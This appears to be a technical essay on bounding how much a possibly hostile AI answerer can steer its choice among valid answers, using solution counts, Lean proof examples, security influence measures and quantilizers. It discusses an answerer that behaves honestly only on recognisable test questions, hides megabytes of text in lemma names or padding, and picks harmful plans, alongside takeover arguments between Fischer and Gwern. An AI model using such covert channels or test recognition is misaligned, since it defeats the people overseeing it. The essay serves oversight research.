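Users do have a suitable secret if they made the question from its answer. For example, they can pick a random string, calculate a short code from it with a public rule, and ask for any string that gives the same code. Every string with that code was equally likely to be picked, so their secret is a uniformly random valid answer. This works well for testing whether an answerer is honest. But people who need an answer usually don't have one yet. An answerer that can recognise test questions can also be honest about those and lie about the rest.

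Holenstein and Künzler describe another option, protocols by Akavia and colleagues that can prove both upper and lower bounds if the users already have approximate statistics about set sizes. In a simple case, if a rule sorts a million strings into 1,000 groups and the answerer proves that 999 of the groups contain at least 990,000 strings in total, the last group can contain at most 10,000.

The same subtraction is useless for a typical checker, which only sorts strings into valid and invalid. If 2^40 of the 2^100 possible strings are valid, the users would need a lower bound on the number of invalid strings that is accurate to about one part in 2^60, and an estimate with a tolerance of 0.8 is far less accurate than that.

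In practice, the users' secret is more likely to be a solution that a person or a weaker, trusted program found earlier. Such a solution can expose a crude lie, such as a claim that the box containing it has no valid answers. But because it isn't a random valid answer, an answerer that can predict what sort of solution people find could admit to all of those and hide the ones that only it can find.

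## How many bits ordinary questions leave open

For many kinds of question, a few lines of arithmetic give a rough estimate of the answerer's discretion without a solver. The estimate is often hundreds of bits and sometimes millions, and it depends heavily on which differences between answers the users choose to count.

### Random constraints

Consider a formula with n variables and m clauses. Each clause picks three variables at random and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it should be true or false, and at least one of the three has to come out as required. A clause therefore rules out one of the eight combinations of its three variables, and any given assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. There are 2^n assignments, so the average number of valid answers is

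2^n × (7/8)^m

With 1,000 variables and 3,500 clauses, the logarithm of this average is 1,000 + 3,500 × log2(7/8) = 1,000 − 674.3, or about 326 bits. Each clause removes only 0.19 bits, compared with about one bit for a random parity constraint.

The typical formula has fewer solutions than the average, because a small number of formulas with very many solutions raise the average. For example, two clauses that share a variable are both satisfied by 25/32 of all assignments if they require the same value for it, and by 24/32 if they require opposite values. The average of these fractions is 24.5/32, or (7/8)², the same as for two clauses that share no variable, so the overlap doesn't change the average number of solutions. But the average of their logarithms is 0.0003 bits lower than the logarithm of their average. In a formula of this size, about 55,000 pairs of clauses share a variable,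 and together they lower the typical figure by about 17 bits.

Longer chains of overlapping clauses lower it further. Monasson and Zecchina calculated a series of such corrections in *The Entropy of the K-Satisfiability Problem*, using methods from statistical physics. Extending their series gives a typical discretion of about 294 bits for 3,500 clauses, or 32 bits less than the logarithm of the average.

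The gap grows with the number of clauses. Monasson and Zecchina cite experiments in which solutions disappear at around 4,170 clauses for 1,000 variables. The logarithm of the average number of solutions is still 197 bits at that point, while they put the typical value at about 144 bits. With 4,500 clauses, the average is 2^133 solutions, even though almost every formula has none.

A typical formula still has more than 2^100 solutions shortly before the point where a few more clauses eliminate them all. Users therefore can't reduce the answerer's choice to a single valid answer by adding clauses of this kind.

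Mathematicians conjecture that nearly all random formulas with the same number of clauses per variable leave about the same number of bits per variable, but they have proved only part of this. *On the concentration of the number of solutions of random satisfiability formulas* (Abbe and Montanari, 2010) proves it for three-variable clauses when there are fewer clauses than variables, except possibly at some ratios of clauses to variables. The estimate of 294 bits at 3.5 clauses per variable rests on physicists' reasoning, which agreed with simulations of up to 28 variables.

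The average can still be used to set an upper limit. At most one formula in a million can have more than a million times the average number of solutions, since otherwise the average would be higher. A factor of a million adds about 20 bits, so 346 bits is enough for all but at most one in a million of these formulas. Calculating this limit doesn't require trusting a solver, but it does require the clauses to be random, which they aren't in most questions that people want answered.

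### Which differences matter

Ordinary questions often have many valid answers that differ only in ways the user doesn't care about. Suppose a hospital has to schedule four patients, Evans, Ford, Gray and Hill, for surgery on the same day. It has two operating rooms, and each can take one patient in the morning and one in the afternoon. Evans and Ford have the same surgeon, so one must go in the morning and the other in the afternoon.

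Evans can have any of the four places. Ford then has two possible places, both in the other half of the day, and Gray and Hill can take the remaining two places in either order. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 valid schedules, or four bits.

If the rooms are identical, the hospital may only care who has surgery in the morning. Evans or Ford must go in the morning, and so must Gray or Hill, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 possibilities. Each is an outcome class containing four schedules that differ only in the rooms. The number of classes changes with what the hospital cares about:

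| What matters to the hospital | Outcome classes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Each patient's room and half-day | 16 | 4 |
| Each patient's room | 6 | 2.6 |
| Each patient's half-day | 4 | 2 |
| Evans's half-day only | 2 | 1 |

Merging answers doesn't always help much. With 20 patients, ten half-days, two identical rooms and no other rules, there are 20! schedules, or 61 bits. Ignoring which room each patient gets halves the number of possibilities for each half-day, which removes ten bits and leaves 51.

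Classes can also differ in size, which affects the limit on harm. Only two of the 16 schedules put Evans and Gray together in the first room, so a schedule picked at random does so one time in eight. An answerer that always chooses this arrangement makes it eight times as likely, even though there are only six classes of room assignments. The limit is a factor of six only if the baseline picks each class equally often.

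The people who will bear the consequences of an answer have to decide, before they see it, which differences matter. Suppose the ventilator in the second room is faulty and only the answerer knows. A hospital that ignores rooms would count two bits, but the answerer could also choose which patients get the faulty ventilator. Users who are unsure whether two answers have the same effect should count them separately, because this at worst overestimates the answerer's discretion, whereas merging answers with different effects underestimates it.

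The hospital can also avoid judging whether the rooms matter by taking only the half-days from the answerer's schedule and tossing a coin to assign the rooms. The answerer then has four options even if one ventilator is faulty. Somebody will still get the faulty one, but the answerer can't choose who.

### Counting only the variables that matter

Projected model counting does this calculation for formulas. *#∃SAT* (Aziz, Chu and colleagues, 2015) calls the variables that matter "priority variables". The hospital's schedule could have one variable for each patient's half-day and another for their room. The formula has 16 models, but the projected count is 4 if only the half-days are priority variables.

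In one test problem, Aziz and colleagues use projected counting to count the starting situations from which a given plan would still reach its goal. Projected counting is also needed if the translation into a formula introduces extra variables whose values the original variables don't determine, because otherwise one answer could be counted several times.

One of their methods sets the priority variables first and then looks for a single solution for the rest. For the hospital, the program would fix who goes in the morning, find one way to assign the rooms, add one to the count and move on without going through the other room assignments. If every variable is a priority variable, this is ordinary model counting, and if none is, the program only has to check whether a solution exists.

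Projected counting can also be harder because alternatives that excluded each other may begin to overlap. The earlier three-variable formula compiled to

(x2 and x3) or (not x2 and x1)

The formula's two alternatives have two models each, for a total of four. If x2 doesn't matter, the formula becomes (x3 or x1). The alternative "x3 is true" allows two settings of x1, and the alternative "x1 is true" allows two settings of x3. Adding these also gives four, but this counts the case where x1 and x3 are both true twice, so the correct projected count is three.

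An approximate projected counter, as *Model Counting in the Wild* (2024) defines it, gives the same kind of guarantee as ApproxMC. The hard part for users is usually stating which variables matter, because a formula has no variable for an effect nobody thought of.

### Formal proofs

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Without a length limit, every provable theorem has infinitely many valid proofs, because anyone can keep adding steps that the proof doesn't need.

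Limiting the length of an answer makes the number of valid answers finite. A one-megabyte file contains 8 million bits, so there are about 2^8,000,000 possible files, and an AI that must answer with one such file has at most 8 million bits of discretion. Lean would reject nearly all of these files as gibberish, so the true figure is lower, but nobody knows by how much.

AI systems now write proofs far larger than this. In August 2026, Anthropic's AI system Claude finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem after eleven days of largely autonomous work. The proof has about 13 million lines, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. If its lines average 40 bytes, the proof takes up 520 megabytes, and a file of that size can carry at most about 4.2 billion bits.

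Names alone leave millions of bits open. The proof contains about 533,000 supporting lemmas that are local to its files. If each had a name of eight lowercase letters, that name could be any of 26^8 strings, which is 37.6 bits. Together, the names would allow about 20 million bits, enough to hide 2.5 megabytes of text without changing any step of the argument.

Padding adds more bits. Math Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) describes how the company's AI system cut its own proof from a peak of 500,000 lines to about 200,000. At 40 bytes per line, this lowers the upper limit from 160 million bits to 64 million for the same theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that about 7% of the non-boilerplate lines in the Fermat proof came from earlier failed attempts. The text of a proof therefore depends partly on how the work happened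 to go.

Unneeded steps are common in AI-written proofs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) examined 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics and found that intermediate claims made 40% of the proofs longer, compared with 13% in Mathlib, the main human-written library for Lean. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) counted 0.81 to 3.22 intermediate claims per theorem in four AI-generated libraries and 0.21 to 0.64 in three human-written ones. The proofs' purpose may explain part of this difference, since one-off proofs by Mathlib's own community have 0.89 claims per theorem. Nobody has suggested that the extra steps contain messages, but if honest systems pad their proofs this much, padding by a hostile one would be hard to notice.

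None of these bits matter to someone who relies only on the theorem being true. Lean has a rule called proof irrelevance, which its language reference says makes any two proofs of the same proposition completely interchangeable. *Definitional equality* gives the example that any two proofs of 2 + 2 = 4 are equal by definition. A later theorem can use an earlier one but can't depend on how it was proved, and Lean removes proofs when it turns a program into executable code. All valid proofs of a theorem therefore fall into one outcome class, so the answerer's discretion is zero bits, or one bit if it may refuse to answer.

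Proof irrelevance applies only to propositions. "The row of four points has a valid colouring" is a proposition, and all its proofs are interchangeable, even those that construct different colourings. Lean doesn't let a program extract a colouring from such a proof. Users who want a colouring have to ask for it as data, and the answerer again has 24 options, or 4.6 bits.

Definitions are data too. If the answerer writes both the definitions and the theorem, it may prove something other than what its users meant. In the Fermat project, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem, and a separate program confirmed that it matched the statement in Mathlib. But Claude also had to define many concepts along the way, and anyone who reuses those definitions depends on Claude's choices, even though Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal.

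The single outcome class also requires that users learn nothing from the file except that it passed. A mathematician who reads the proof could find the kind of encoded threat that worried Christiano. Users can also learn something from how long the proof takes to check. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did* reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who leads a project to formalise the same theorem, found that Claude's proof takes nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib.

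The checker may also have bugs. People have recently found errors in Lean that could cause it to accept a false theorem, so Buzzard asked an AI agent to flag every line of the Fermat project that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent flagged about 100 lines out of more than 13 million, few enough for a person to read.

### Programs that meet a specification

Asher and Pellegrino compare a theorem to a function in a program, because anyone who uses a theorem depends only on its statement. But a program's users also depend on what it does when it runs, and specifications often leave part of that open. No one seems to have published a count of the programs that meet any realistic specification, but a small case gives an idea of the numbers.

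Suppose a clinic asks for a program that sorts its waiting list by urgency. The list has 30 patients, six at each of five levels of urgency, and the specification has no rule for breaking ties. The six patients at each level can appear in any of 6! = 720 orders. There are therefore 720^5 correct lists, which leaves about 47.5 bits of choice, and a program could put patients from a certain district last in every tie.

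The same program will sort many lists. If it has to handle a million different lists of this kind and could break the ties separately for each, there are 47.5 million bits of possible behaviour. But a short program can't encode that many separate decisions. If the clinic accepts only programs of up to 1,000 bytes, there are at most about 2^8,000 of them, so the discretion is at most about 8,000 bits. Limiting the length of an answer therefore limits the number of outcome classes, even if nobody can say what the classes are.

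Tightening the specification helps more. If the clinic adds that ties go to the patient with the earlier referral, and then to the one with the lower patient number, every list has exactly one correct order. All programs that always produce that order belong to the same outcome class, provided they do nothing else and the clinic doesn't care about speed. But the clinic would need a proof that the program is correct for every list. If the checker only tries 1,000 sample lists, the valid answers include every program that sorts those correctly, whatever it does with the rest.

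Without a tight specification, users usually can't group the valid programs by behaviour. A classic result in computer science shows that no general method can determine whether two programs always produce the same output. Renaming variables and deleting comments can make some obviously equivalent programs identical, but programs with the same behaviour can be written in entirely different ways.

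### Protein sequences

Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, and much of what a protein does depends on how it folds. A chain of 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, or 432 bits. *Evolutionary Innovations and the Organization of Protein Functions in Genotype Space* roughly estimates that perhaps no more than one sequence in 10,000 folds into a stable structure. At that rate, about 10^126 sequences remain, or 419 bits, so requiring stability removes only about 13 bits.

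A designer usually wants a particular structure. If the 10^126 sequences were divided among a million structures, each would have 10^120 sequences on average, or 399 bits. But some structures are much easier to design than others, so, as with the random formulas, the average may be a poor estimate of the typical case.

*Benchmarking Inverse Statistical Approaches for Protein Structure and Design with Exactly* estimates the number of valid sequences for one structure at a time. It uses lattice proteins, simplified models whose chains fold along the lines of a grid. A computer can calculate the probability that a sequence will fold into a given structure, and the sequence counts as valid if that probability is above, say, 0.995. There are far too many valid sequences to list, so the method samples about 50,000, fits a probability model to the patterns in the sample, and calculates the model's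 entropy.

If all N valid sequences were equally likely under the fitted model, its entropy would be exactly log2 N bits. For example, a position where ten amino acids occur equally often, independently of other positions, would contribute log2 10, or about 3.3 bits. The estimate is only as good as the sample, so the sample must not come from the answerer.

Users also have little basis for merging protein sequences into outcome classes. Two proteins with the same structure can bind to different molecules or provoke different immune reactions, and nobody can reliably predict all such effects from the sequence. If a design only needs the right structure, the AI may therefore have hundreds of bits of choice that could matter.

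DNA adds another choice, which is easier to remove. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters, and 61 of these groups stand for the 20 amino acids, so most amino acids have several spellings. For a random chain of 100 amino acids, the spelling leaves about 142 bits of choice on average. The spelling can affect how much of the protein a cell makes, so a laboratory shouldn't assume it is irrelevant. The laboratory can ask the answerer for the amino acids alone and translate them into DNA with a fixed table, which leaves the answerer no choice of spelling.

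## A test in computer security: how many values an attacker can force

A count in bits is more useful if high counts coincide with real danger. Computer security offers a test of this. An attacker who sends data to a server is much like an answerer, because the attacker can choose any data that passes the server program's checks, and the program then computes with it. *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence* (Newsome, McCamant and Song, 2009) defines the attacker's influence over a program variable as the base-2 logarithm of the number of values the attacker can make the variable take.

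### Influence over a variable

One of their examples is a range check. *Abstract Model Counting* (Phan and Malacaria, 2014) uses a version in which the program adds 8 to any input below 16 and returns 8 for any input of 16 or more. The input is a 32-bit number, so the attacker has over four billion to choose from, but the result is always one of the 16 values from 8 to 23, which amounts to four bits of influence.

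Influence therefore depends on how many different results the attacker can force, not on how many inputs the program accepts. The input 0 and all inputs from 16 upwards lead to the same result, 8, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing among them.

In another example, a branch in the program sets a 32-bit variable to one of two values. If one value is all zeros and the other all ones, the attacker can change all 32 digits, but only together, so the influence is one bit.

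Newsome and colleagues chose a worst-case count over an average because an attacker picks the input. In the range check, a random input almost always gives 8, and the result's entropy (the average uncertainty about it) is only about a ten-millionth of a bit. But an attacker who wants the result 23 can get it by sending 15.

### Telling attacks from false alarms

Newsome and colleagues used the measure to identify false alarms. Taint analysis, a common way to detect break-ins, marks all data that arrives from the network and every value computed from it. It gives a warning if the program is about to use a marked value as the address of its next instruction, because an attacker who controls that address can take over the machine.

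A program may also legitimately jump to an address that depends on network data. For example, a server might read the type of a request, look up the matching routine in a table and jump to it. An attacker can then reach only the routines that the server's programmers put in the table.

The experiment measured influence for warnings from vulnerable network servers, including the ones that the Blaster and SQL Slammer worms attacked. The largest influence in a legitimate case was 4.17 bits, or 18 values. The smallest in an attack was about 26 bits, or 67 million values. Any threshold between the two would have separated these attacks from the legitimate cases.

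This is good evidence that the count can separate attacks from false alarms, but the two worms date from 2003, so nobody had designed them to stay below a threshold. An attacker who knew the threshold could look for a bug that allows only a few values, including a useful one. Newsome and colleagues warned that a small set of values doesn't guarantee safety. If a variable can take only two values and one is the address of a routine that deletes the server's files, an attacker needs only one bit of control to delete them.

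An analysis tool follows a run of the program and builds a formula for how the variable depends on the input. A solver then determines which values are possible, and can list them if there are only a few. For larger sets, *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (Lacombe and Bardin, 2025) describes how the solver finds the smallest and largest possible values, splits the range into intervals and tests random values in each. For example, if the range covers all 32-bit numbers and about one in 64 of the tested values is possible, the estimate is 2^26 values, or 26 bits.

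A formula built from a single run covers only inputs that take the program through the same branches. For the range check, a run with the input 5 gives the correct four bits, but a run with the input 1,000 gives zero bits because every input on that path leads to 8. In the example with two values, either path gives zero bits, although the correct answer is one bit.

Following only one path can therefore underestimate an attacker's influence. Lacombe and Bardin suggest analysing several paths and merging the sets of values, which loses no precision. But the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of branches, so a tool often can't follow them all.

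### Contamination and suppression

An attacker can also do damage by destroying information, which a count of possible values doesn't measure separately. In *Quantification of Integrity*, Clarkson and Schneider distinguish two kinds of damage, contamination and suppression. Contamination is the amount of information about untrusted inputs that a user can learn from a program's trusted inputs and outputs. Suppression is the amount of information about the correct output that the actual output doesn't convey.

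Suppose a program should simply repeat a trusted input t, and an attacker supplies another input u. Clarkson and Schneider compare three faulty versions:

| What the program outputs | Contamination | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Both t and u | yes | no |
| t with random digits flipped | no | yes |
| t with a digit flipped wherever u has a 1 | yes | yes |

If t and u are single random digits, the last version has one bit of each. A user who knows t can work out u from the output, but one who sees only the output learns nothing about t.

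Another of their examples is a program that should add up ten numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. By mistake, it also adds an eleventh number, a random 0 or 1 from the attacker. This suppresses about 0.93 bits of information about the correct total. The figure is slightly below one bit because some outputs reveal the correct total. If the output is 0, for instance, all the numbers must have been 0.

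Suppression measures lost information, so a program can give wrong answers and still have no suppression. If the correct output is always 42, a program that always prints 41 has none, because there was never any uncertainty about the correct output. A checker would reject 41, but it would still allow something closer to contamination, because an answerer can put its own information into a correct answer.

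In *Calculating Quantitative Integrity and Security for Imperative Programs*, Chothia, Novakovic and Singh built the first tool that calculates these measures automatically. One of their examples is Libor, an estimate of the interest rate at which London banks lend to each other. Libor is an average of figures the banks report, and some banks tried to rig it with false reports. Contamination measures how much control such a bank has over the result, and suppression measures how far the bank can obscure the true rate, even if it can't steer the result.

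But contamination depends on how the attacker behaves, so it can fail to detect the most determined attacker. Suppose three honest banks report 4%, and a fourth can report anything from 3% to 5% in steps of 0.2 percentage points. The fourth bank can force 11 different averages, so its influence is about 3.5 bits. If it always reports 5%, the average rises from 4% to 4.25%. The contamination is still zero, because anyone who knows that the bank always reports 5% learns nothing new from the average. The entropy of a hostile answerer's replies can be zero for the same reason.

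Clarkson and Schneider write that influence equals contamination in a single run if the program uses no randomness and every input is either fixed or under the attacker's control. The two are equal only if the possible outputs are also equally likely. For example, when the range check receives a random 32-bit input, a run that outputs 9 has 32 bits of contamination, because only one input in four billion leads to 9. A run that outputs 8 has almost none, but the influence is four bits in both cases.

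### Why the number of outputs limits a leak

The same count limits how much a program can reveal about a secret. Leakage is information that flows from secret inputs to public outputs. Clarkson and Schneider point out that contamination has the same definition, with untrusted inputs in place of secret ones and trusted outputs in place of public ones.

A program with N possible outputs leaks at most log2 N bits, a limit that Phan and Malacaria call the channel capacity theorem. For average information, the limit holds because an output can't convey more information about a secret than the output's own entropy, which is at most log2 N.

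The theorem also holds for the worst-case measure that Smith proposed, which is based on the chance of guessing a secret in one try. Suppose the input to the range check is a secret 32-bit number instead of an attacker's message. Before seeing the output, an observer guesses the secret with probability 1/2^32. Afterwards, any output from 9 to 23 identifies it exactly, while 8 leaves 2^32 − 15 possibilities. The chance of a correct guess is then

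15/2^32 + (2^32 − 15)/2^32 × 1/(2^32 − 15) = 16/2^32

The chance has risen by a factor of 16, which is four bits and exactly the limit.

Seeing the output of a program with 16 possible outputs can make an observer at most 16 times as likely to guess correctly. An observer who hasn't seen the output can pick one of the 16 at random and guess as if it were the real one. The pick is right one time in 16, so this observer succeeds at least a sixteenth as often as someone who has seen the output. The N-fold limit on harm from the worst valid answer also comes from comparing an informed choice with a random one.

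To find N, Phan and Malacaria's tools fix the binary digits of the output one at a time and use an automatic program checker to test whether any output has those digits. For the range check, they start with the last digit. No output ends in five 1s, because any such number is at least 31, so a single test rules out 2^27 numbers. The tools can also stop as soon as the count passes a chosen limit, which is enough to find out whether a program leaks more than, say, ten bits. Without a limit, the work grows with the number of outputs, so measuring a large leak may take exponentially many tests.

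Later methods gave up exactness to handle larger programs. *Static Evaluation of Noninterference Using Approximate Model Counting* (Zhou, Qian and colleagues, 2018) measured leaks with approximate counts that become more accurate with more computation. One of its cases was a search engine where the size of the auto-complete responses can reveal a user's query.

### Bugs with the same count and different dangers

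Lacombe and Bardin tested how well influence measures danger when the task is to decide which bugs to fix first. They give the example of two bugs in a program that removes a 40-byte header from a message and copies the rest into a 256-byte space.

If the whole message is shorter than 40 bytes, subtracting 40 gives a negative number, which the computer treats as a number just below 2^64. The program then tries to copy an impossibly large amount of data and crashes. If the message is too long, the program uses a leftover number from the attacker as the size. The attacker can then overwrite up to 40 bytes past the end of the space, possibly including the address of the next instruction, and take control.

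Each bug allows 40 harmful sizes, so both have an influence of 5.32 bits. To tell the bugs apart, Lacombe and Bardin give each size a weight that falls as the overflow grows, since a small overflow is more likely to reach something useful without causing a crash. On their scale, the bug that crashes the program scores about zero and the other scores 5.36.

A bug that gives an attacker more influence can even be less dangerous than one that gives less. On ordinary 64-bit Linux systems, the address of a program's next instruction must begin with two zero bytes. Suppose a bug lets an attacker overwrite an eight-byte address with text in which no byte can be zero. The attacker can choose among 255^8 values, or almost 64 bits, but none of them is a valid address. Another bug, CVE-2023-43338, lets an attacker choose any value below 2^48, which is only 48 bits but includes every valid address.

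Lacombe and Bardin then sorted 15 bugs into low, medium and high danger. They report that the plain count matched their manual judgement for 7 bugs and the weighted count matched it for all 15. The plain count actually matches 8, because they scored cve-2023-43338 inconsistently with their own definition. They define the score as a ratio of logarithms, which is 48/64 = 0.75 for this bug, but they give it about 10^-5, which is its share of all 2^64 values. A score of 0.75 puts the bug in the high group, where they placed it by hand.

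The weighted count's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the same two people chose the weights and judged the bugs. But Lacombe and Bardin did use the method to find a mistake in an earlier evaluation of two bugs in U-Boot, a program that starts up computers. The evaluators thought that one bug let an attacker write anywhere in memory, while the other could only cause a crash. Lacombe and Bardin found that the two bugs allowed exactly the same values, and that the code contained security checks the evaluators had apparently missed.

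Weighting requires knowing which values are possible, not just how many there are. Lacombe and Bardin's algorithm finds the smallest and largest possible values, then checks whether every value in between is also possible. Suppose a variable can be 40 or any value from 8 to 23. The solver finds the range 8 to 40 and an impossible value inside it, say 30. The algorithm splits the range there and repeats the search on both sides, which leaves 8 to 23 and the single value 40.

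On their test programs, this took 11 minutes in total, compared with more than two hours for their reimplementation of Newsome and colleagues' method. If the algorithm stops early, the remaining ranges still contain every possible value, so they give an upper limit on the count.

### Where an AI that picks answers differs

In the server experiment, high influence was a sign of attack because well-behaved programs rarely let network data freely determine an instruction address. But many questions for an AI system leave hundreds of bits of discretion, whether or not the answerer is hostile. A threshold between 4.17 and 26 bits would flag all of these questions and give no information about the answerer's aims.

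The security researchers also knew where the danger was, because an instruction address has a precise effect and they could say which addresses were valid. The effects of a protein or a circuit come after its users have accepted it, so those users would have little basis for the weights that Lacombe and Bardin rely on.

The researchers did not have to rely on the attacker to count the values it could force, because an ordinary solver could analyse the servers' code. Users of a very capable AI might have to rely on the AI to count its own valid answers.

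A count of possible values can also overstate what a human attacker can force, because the attacker may be unable to find an input that produces a given value. If a variable is a 256-bit cryptographic hash of the input, about 2^256 values may be possible, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a particular one. An answerer might be much better than a human at finding such inputs.

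## How common harmful answers are among the valid ones

A count of valid answers is of little use for judging risk without the harmful share, the fraction of those answers that would do harm if used. Opinions on the size of this share range from almost zero to nearly 100%, mainly because people have different kinds of harm in mind.

### Why dangerous answers might be rare

In *How to safely use an optimizer* (LessWrong, March 29, 2024), Simon Fischer argues that the number of dangerous satisfactory answers, |D|, is far smaller than the number of all satisfactory answers, |S|. The answers in D are dangerous because they also achieve some goal of the answerer's that its users don't share. Fischer infers that few answers do this, because achieving a second goal with the same answer takes a lot of optimization.

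The inference relies on Yudkowsky's idea of measuring optimization by how small a target a system hits. Fischer isn't convinced that small targets are always hard to hit, but he thinks that a target that is hard to hit must be small. He is right about this, because random guessing would soon find a large target. (His footnote mistakenly swaps "small" and "big".)

Fischer's random constraints keep about one answer in m, where m must satisfy |D| ≪ m < |S| (≪ means "far smaller than"). Even an all-powerful oracle will then probably have no dangerous answer to give. He expects many values of m to work because planning to take over the world is so difficult, but he doesn't know how to choose one in practice.

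The gap in his argument is that takeover plans must be rare among all possible strings if they are hard to find, but they could be much more common among satisfactory answers, which are also rare. Suppose one string in 2^100 would let the AI take over and one in 2^90 is satisfactory. If the two properties are independent, one satisfactory answer in 2^100 is dangerous. If every takeover plan is satisfactory, the dangerous share is one in 2^10, or about one in 1,000.

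The overlap between harmful and valid answers probably grows as requests become more ambitious. One commenter doubted that D would be much smaller than S for anything close to a "pivotal act" (an action big enough to change the world's prospects), because most such acts involve technology that could easily be used to take over the world. Fischer gives the example of asking the AI in charge of a paperclip factory for 10^30 paperclips. At a gram each, they would weigh more than 150 Earths, so no plan that delivers them is safe. He therefore restricts the method to modest goals, with a standard for "satisfactory" that most safe answers can meet.

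An oracle with limited abilities might be safe even if some dangerous answers meet the constraints. Suppose one string in 2^90 is satisfactory, one in 2^100 is both satisfactory and dangerous, and the oracle can find strings as rare as one in 2^105. If the constraints rule out all but one in 2^10 of each kind, satisfactory answers become as rare as one in 2^100 and dangerous ones as rare as one in 2^110. The oracle can then still find a satisfactory answer but not a dangerous one. This assumes that how hard an answer is to find depends only on how rare it is, which Fischer says he hasn't examined in detail.

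### Plans that are insecure by default

Gwern objected in the comments that most harm comes from what a plan leaves out. A single gap can make a plan insecure, so insecure plans far outnumber secure ones.

In Gwern's first example, the AI isn't hostile. Users ask it dozens of times for a plan to cure cancer, study every plan and find nothing suspicious. They carry one out, and the next day strangers are passing around copies of the AI, because nobody had set passwords on the databases. The AI knew this was a common mistake but didn't mention it, because passwords have nothing to do with curing cancer and nobody had asked about them.

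Most valid plans can be harmful even when each part is usually secure. If a plan has 20 parts and a typical valid plan has a 90% chance of securing each one, independently of the others, only 12% of valid plans secure all 20. The other 88% are harmful, so it hardly matters how many bits of discretion the answerer has.

Another commenter asked about a backdoor in AI-written software that works only in combination with an obscure compiler bug and a hardware bug that depends on exact timing. Fischer replied that his method suits this case well, since such backdoors should be very rare among all valid programs. If a backdoor needs 60 binary choices to be made one particular way, only about one program in 2^60 has it. Fischer and Gwern can both be right, because this kind of backdoor depends on many specific choices, while a single mistake may be enough to create a security hole.

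In Gwern's second example, the AI chooses between a secure and an insecure database, which gives it one bit of steering. Picking the insecure one every time instead of half the time doubles the risk from 50% to 100%, the most the N-fold bound allows for two options. The increase is this large only because the risk starts at 50%.

Fischer agreed with the commenter who replied that one permitted bit only allows a choice between two complete plans, which raises the risk to 75%. In general, if a share p of the plans is harmful, the risk from such a choice is 2p − p². This exceeds the risk from a single random plan by p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half, as in Gwern's example. But a choice among ten random plans would raise the risk in his example to 99.9%. That choice takes only 3.3 bits, far fewer than most questions leave open.

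Fischer didn't think the leak was a serious problem for his method, because users could keep the oracle's computer offline and carry out the plan on a different one. Gwern replied that one might also have expected people to keep language models off the internet, and they didn't. Fischer conceded that his method can't make everyone careful, but maintained that it removes the most dangerous opponent, a superintelligence choosing the answer.

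Some omissions are also easy to fix once users know about them. A checker that rejects any plan with a default password removes all such plans from the valid answers. This doesn't help with hazards the users have never heard of. One commenter compared that situation to giving James Watt a nuclear power plant without telling him about radioactivity.

### Choosing at random from the best fraction

Fischer's method belongs to a family that its supporters call soft optimization, which looks for answers that are good enough instead of the best possible. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an earlier member of this family, the quantilizer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer takes a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take, and ranks them by how well they are expected to do. It then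 picks one at random from the top fraction q.

For example, suppose a delivery firm has 10,000 schedules written by its human dispatchers, and ten of them would cause a crash because they give drivers too little rest. A schedule picked at random causes a crash one time in 1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 ranks the schedules by speed and picks one of the fastest 100 at random. Schedules with less rest may be faster, so all ten bad ones could be in that group, which would raise the risk to its maximum of one in ten. A program that always chose the fastest schedule might cause a crash every time.

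If no action has a negative cost, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and multiplies the remaining probabilities by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. MIRI adds that no other strategy with this limit on cost can do better. Any such strategy can make each action at most 1/q times as likely, and the quantilizer raises the probabilities of the best actions by that full factor.

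The factor 1/q corresponds to log2(1/q) bits of selection, which is 3.3 bits for the top tenth and 6.6 bits for the top hundredth. If the trusted distribution is uniform over N valid answers and q is 1/N, the quantilizer always picks the top answer and the limit is a factor of N. With q = 0.01, the limit is a factor of 100 even if there are 2^326 valid answers.

The limit holds for any ranking, including one designed to do harm, so an untrusted AI could make the selection as long as a trusted program supplies the candidates. If the program draws 100 schedules at random from the dispatchers' files and lets the AI pick one, the chance that at least one of the 100 is bad is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. The AI's chance of picking a bad schedule can't be higher than that, whatever it knows about the drivers.

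Users whose questions only the AI can answer have no such files to draw from. Fischer points out that his constraints can imitate a random draw if m is about equal to |S|, since about one satisfactory answer then survives. A dangerous answer survives with probability at most |D|/|S|, which is the harmful share, so a hostile answerer can do no more harm than a random choice would. But often no answer survives. This happens about 37% of the time if each answer survives independently of the others.

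### When the limit on cost fails

MIRI warns that quantilizers depend heavily on the trusted distribution and can do badly in repeated decisions. Ten decisions with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions 10^10 times as likely as under the trusted distribution, an increase of about 33 bits. If each action causes harm separately and the harms add up, the total expected harm still grows at most tenfold. If the harm depends on a combination of actions, the only bound is the factor of 10^10.

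The limit can also fail if ordinary actions have large hidden benefits as well as large hidden harms. If 99 of every 100 schedules bring an unrecorded benefit of $1,000 and the last brings an unrecorded loss of $99,000, the average is zero, so the dispatchers seem to do no harm. But if the loss-making schedules are the fastest 1%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 loses $99,000 every time, even though the limit on its average loss is 100 times zero, or zero.

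Carey (2019) proved in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* that quantilization gives the best guarantee if there is a limit on how good the unrecorded effects can be. If there is no limit on how good or how bad they can be, only plain imitation of the people who supplied the examples has a guarantee.

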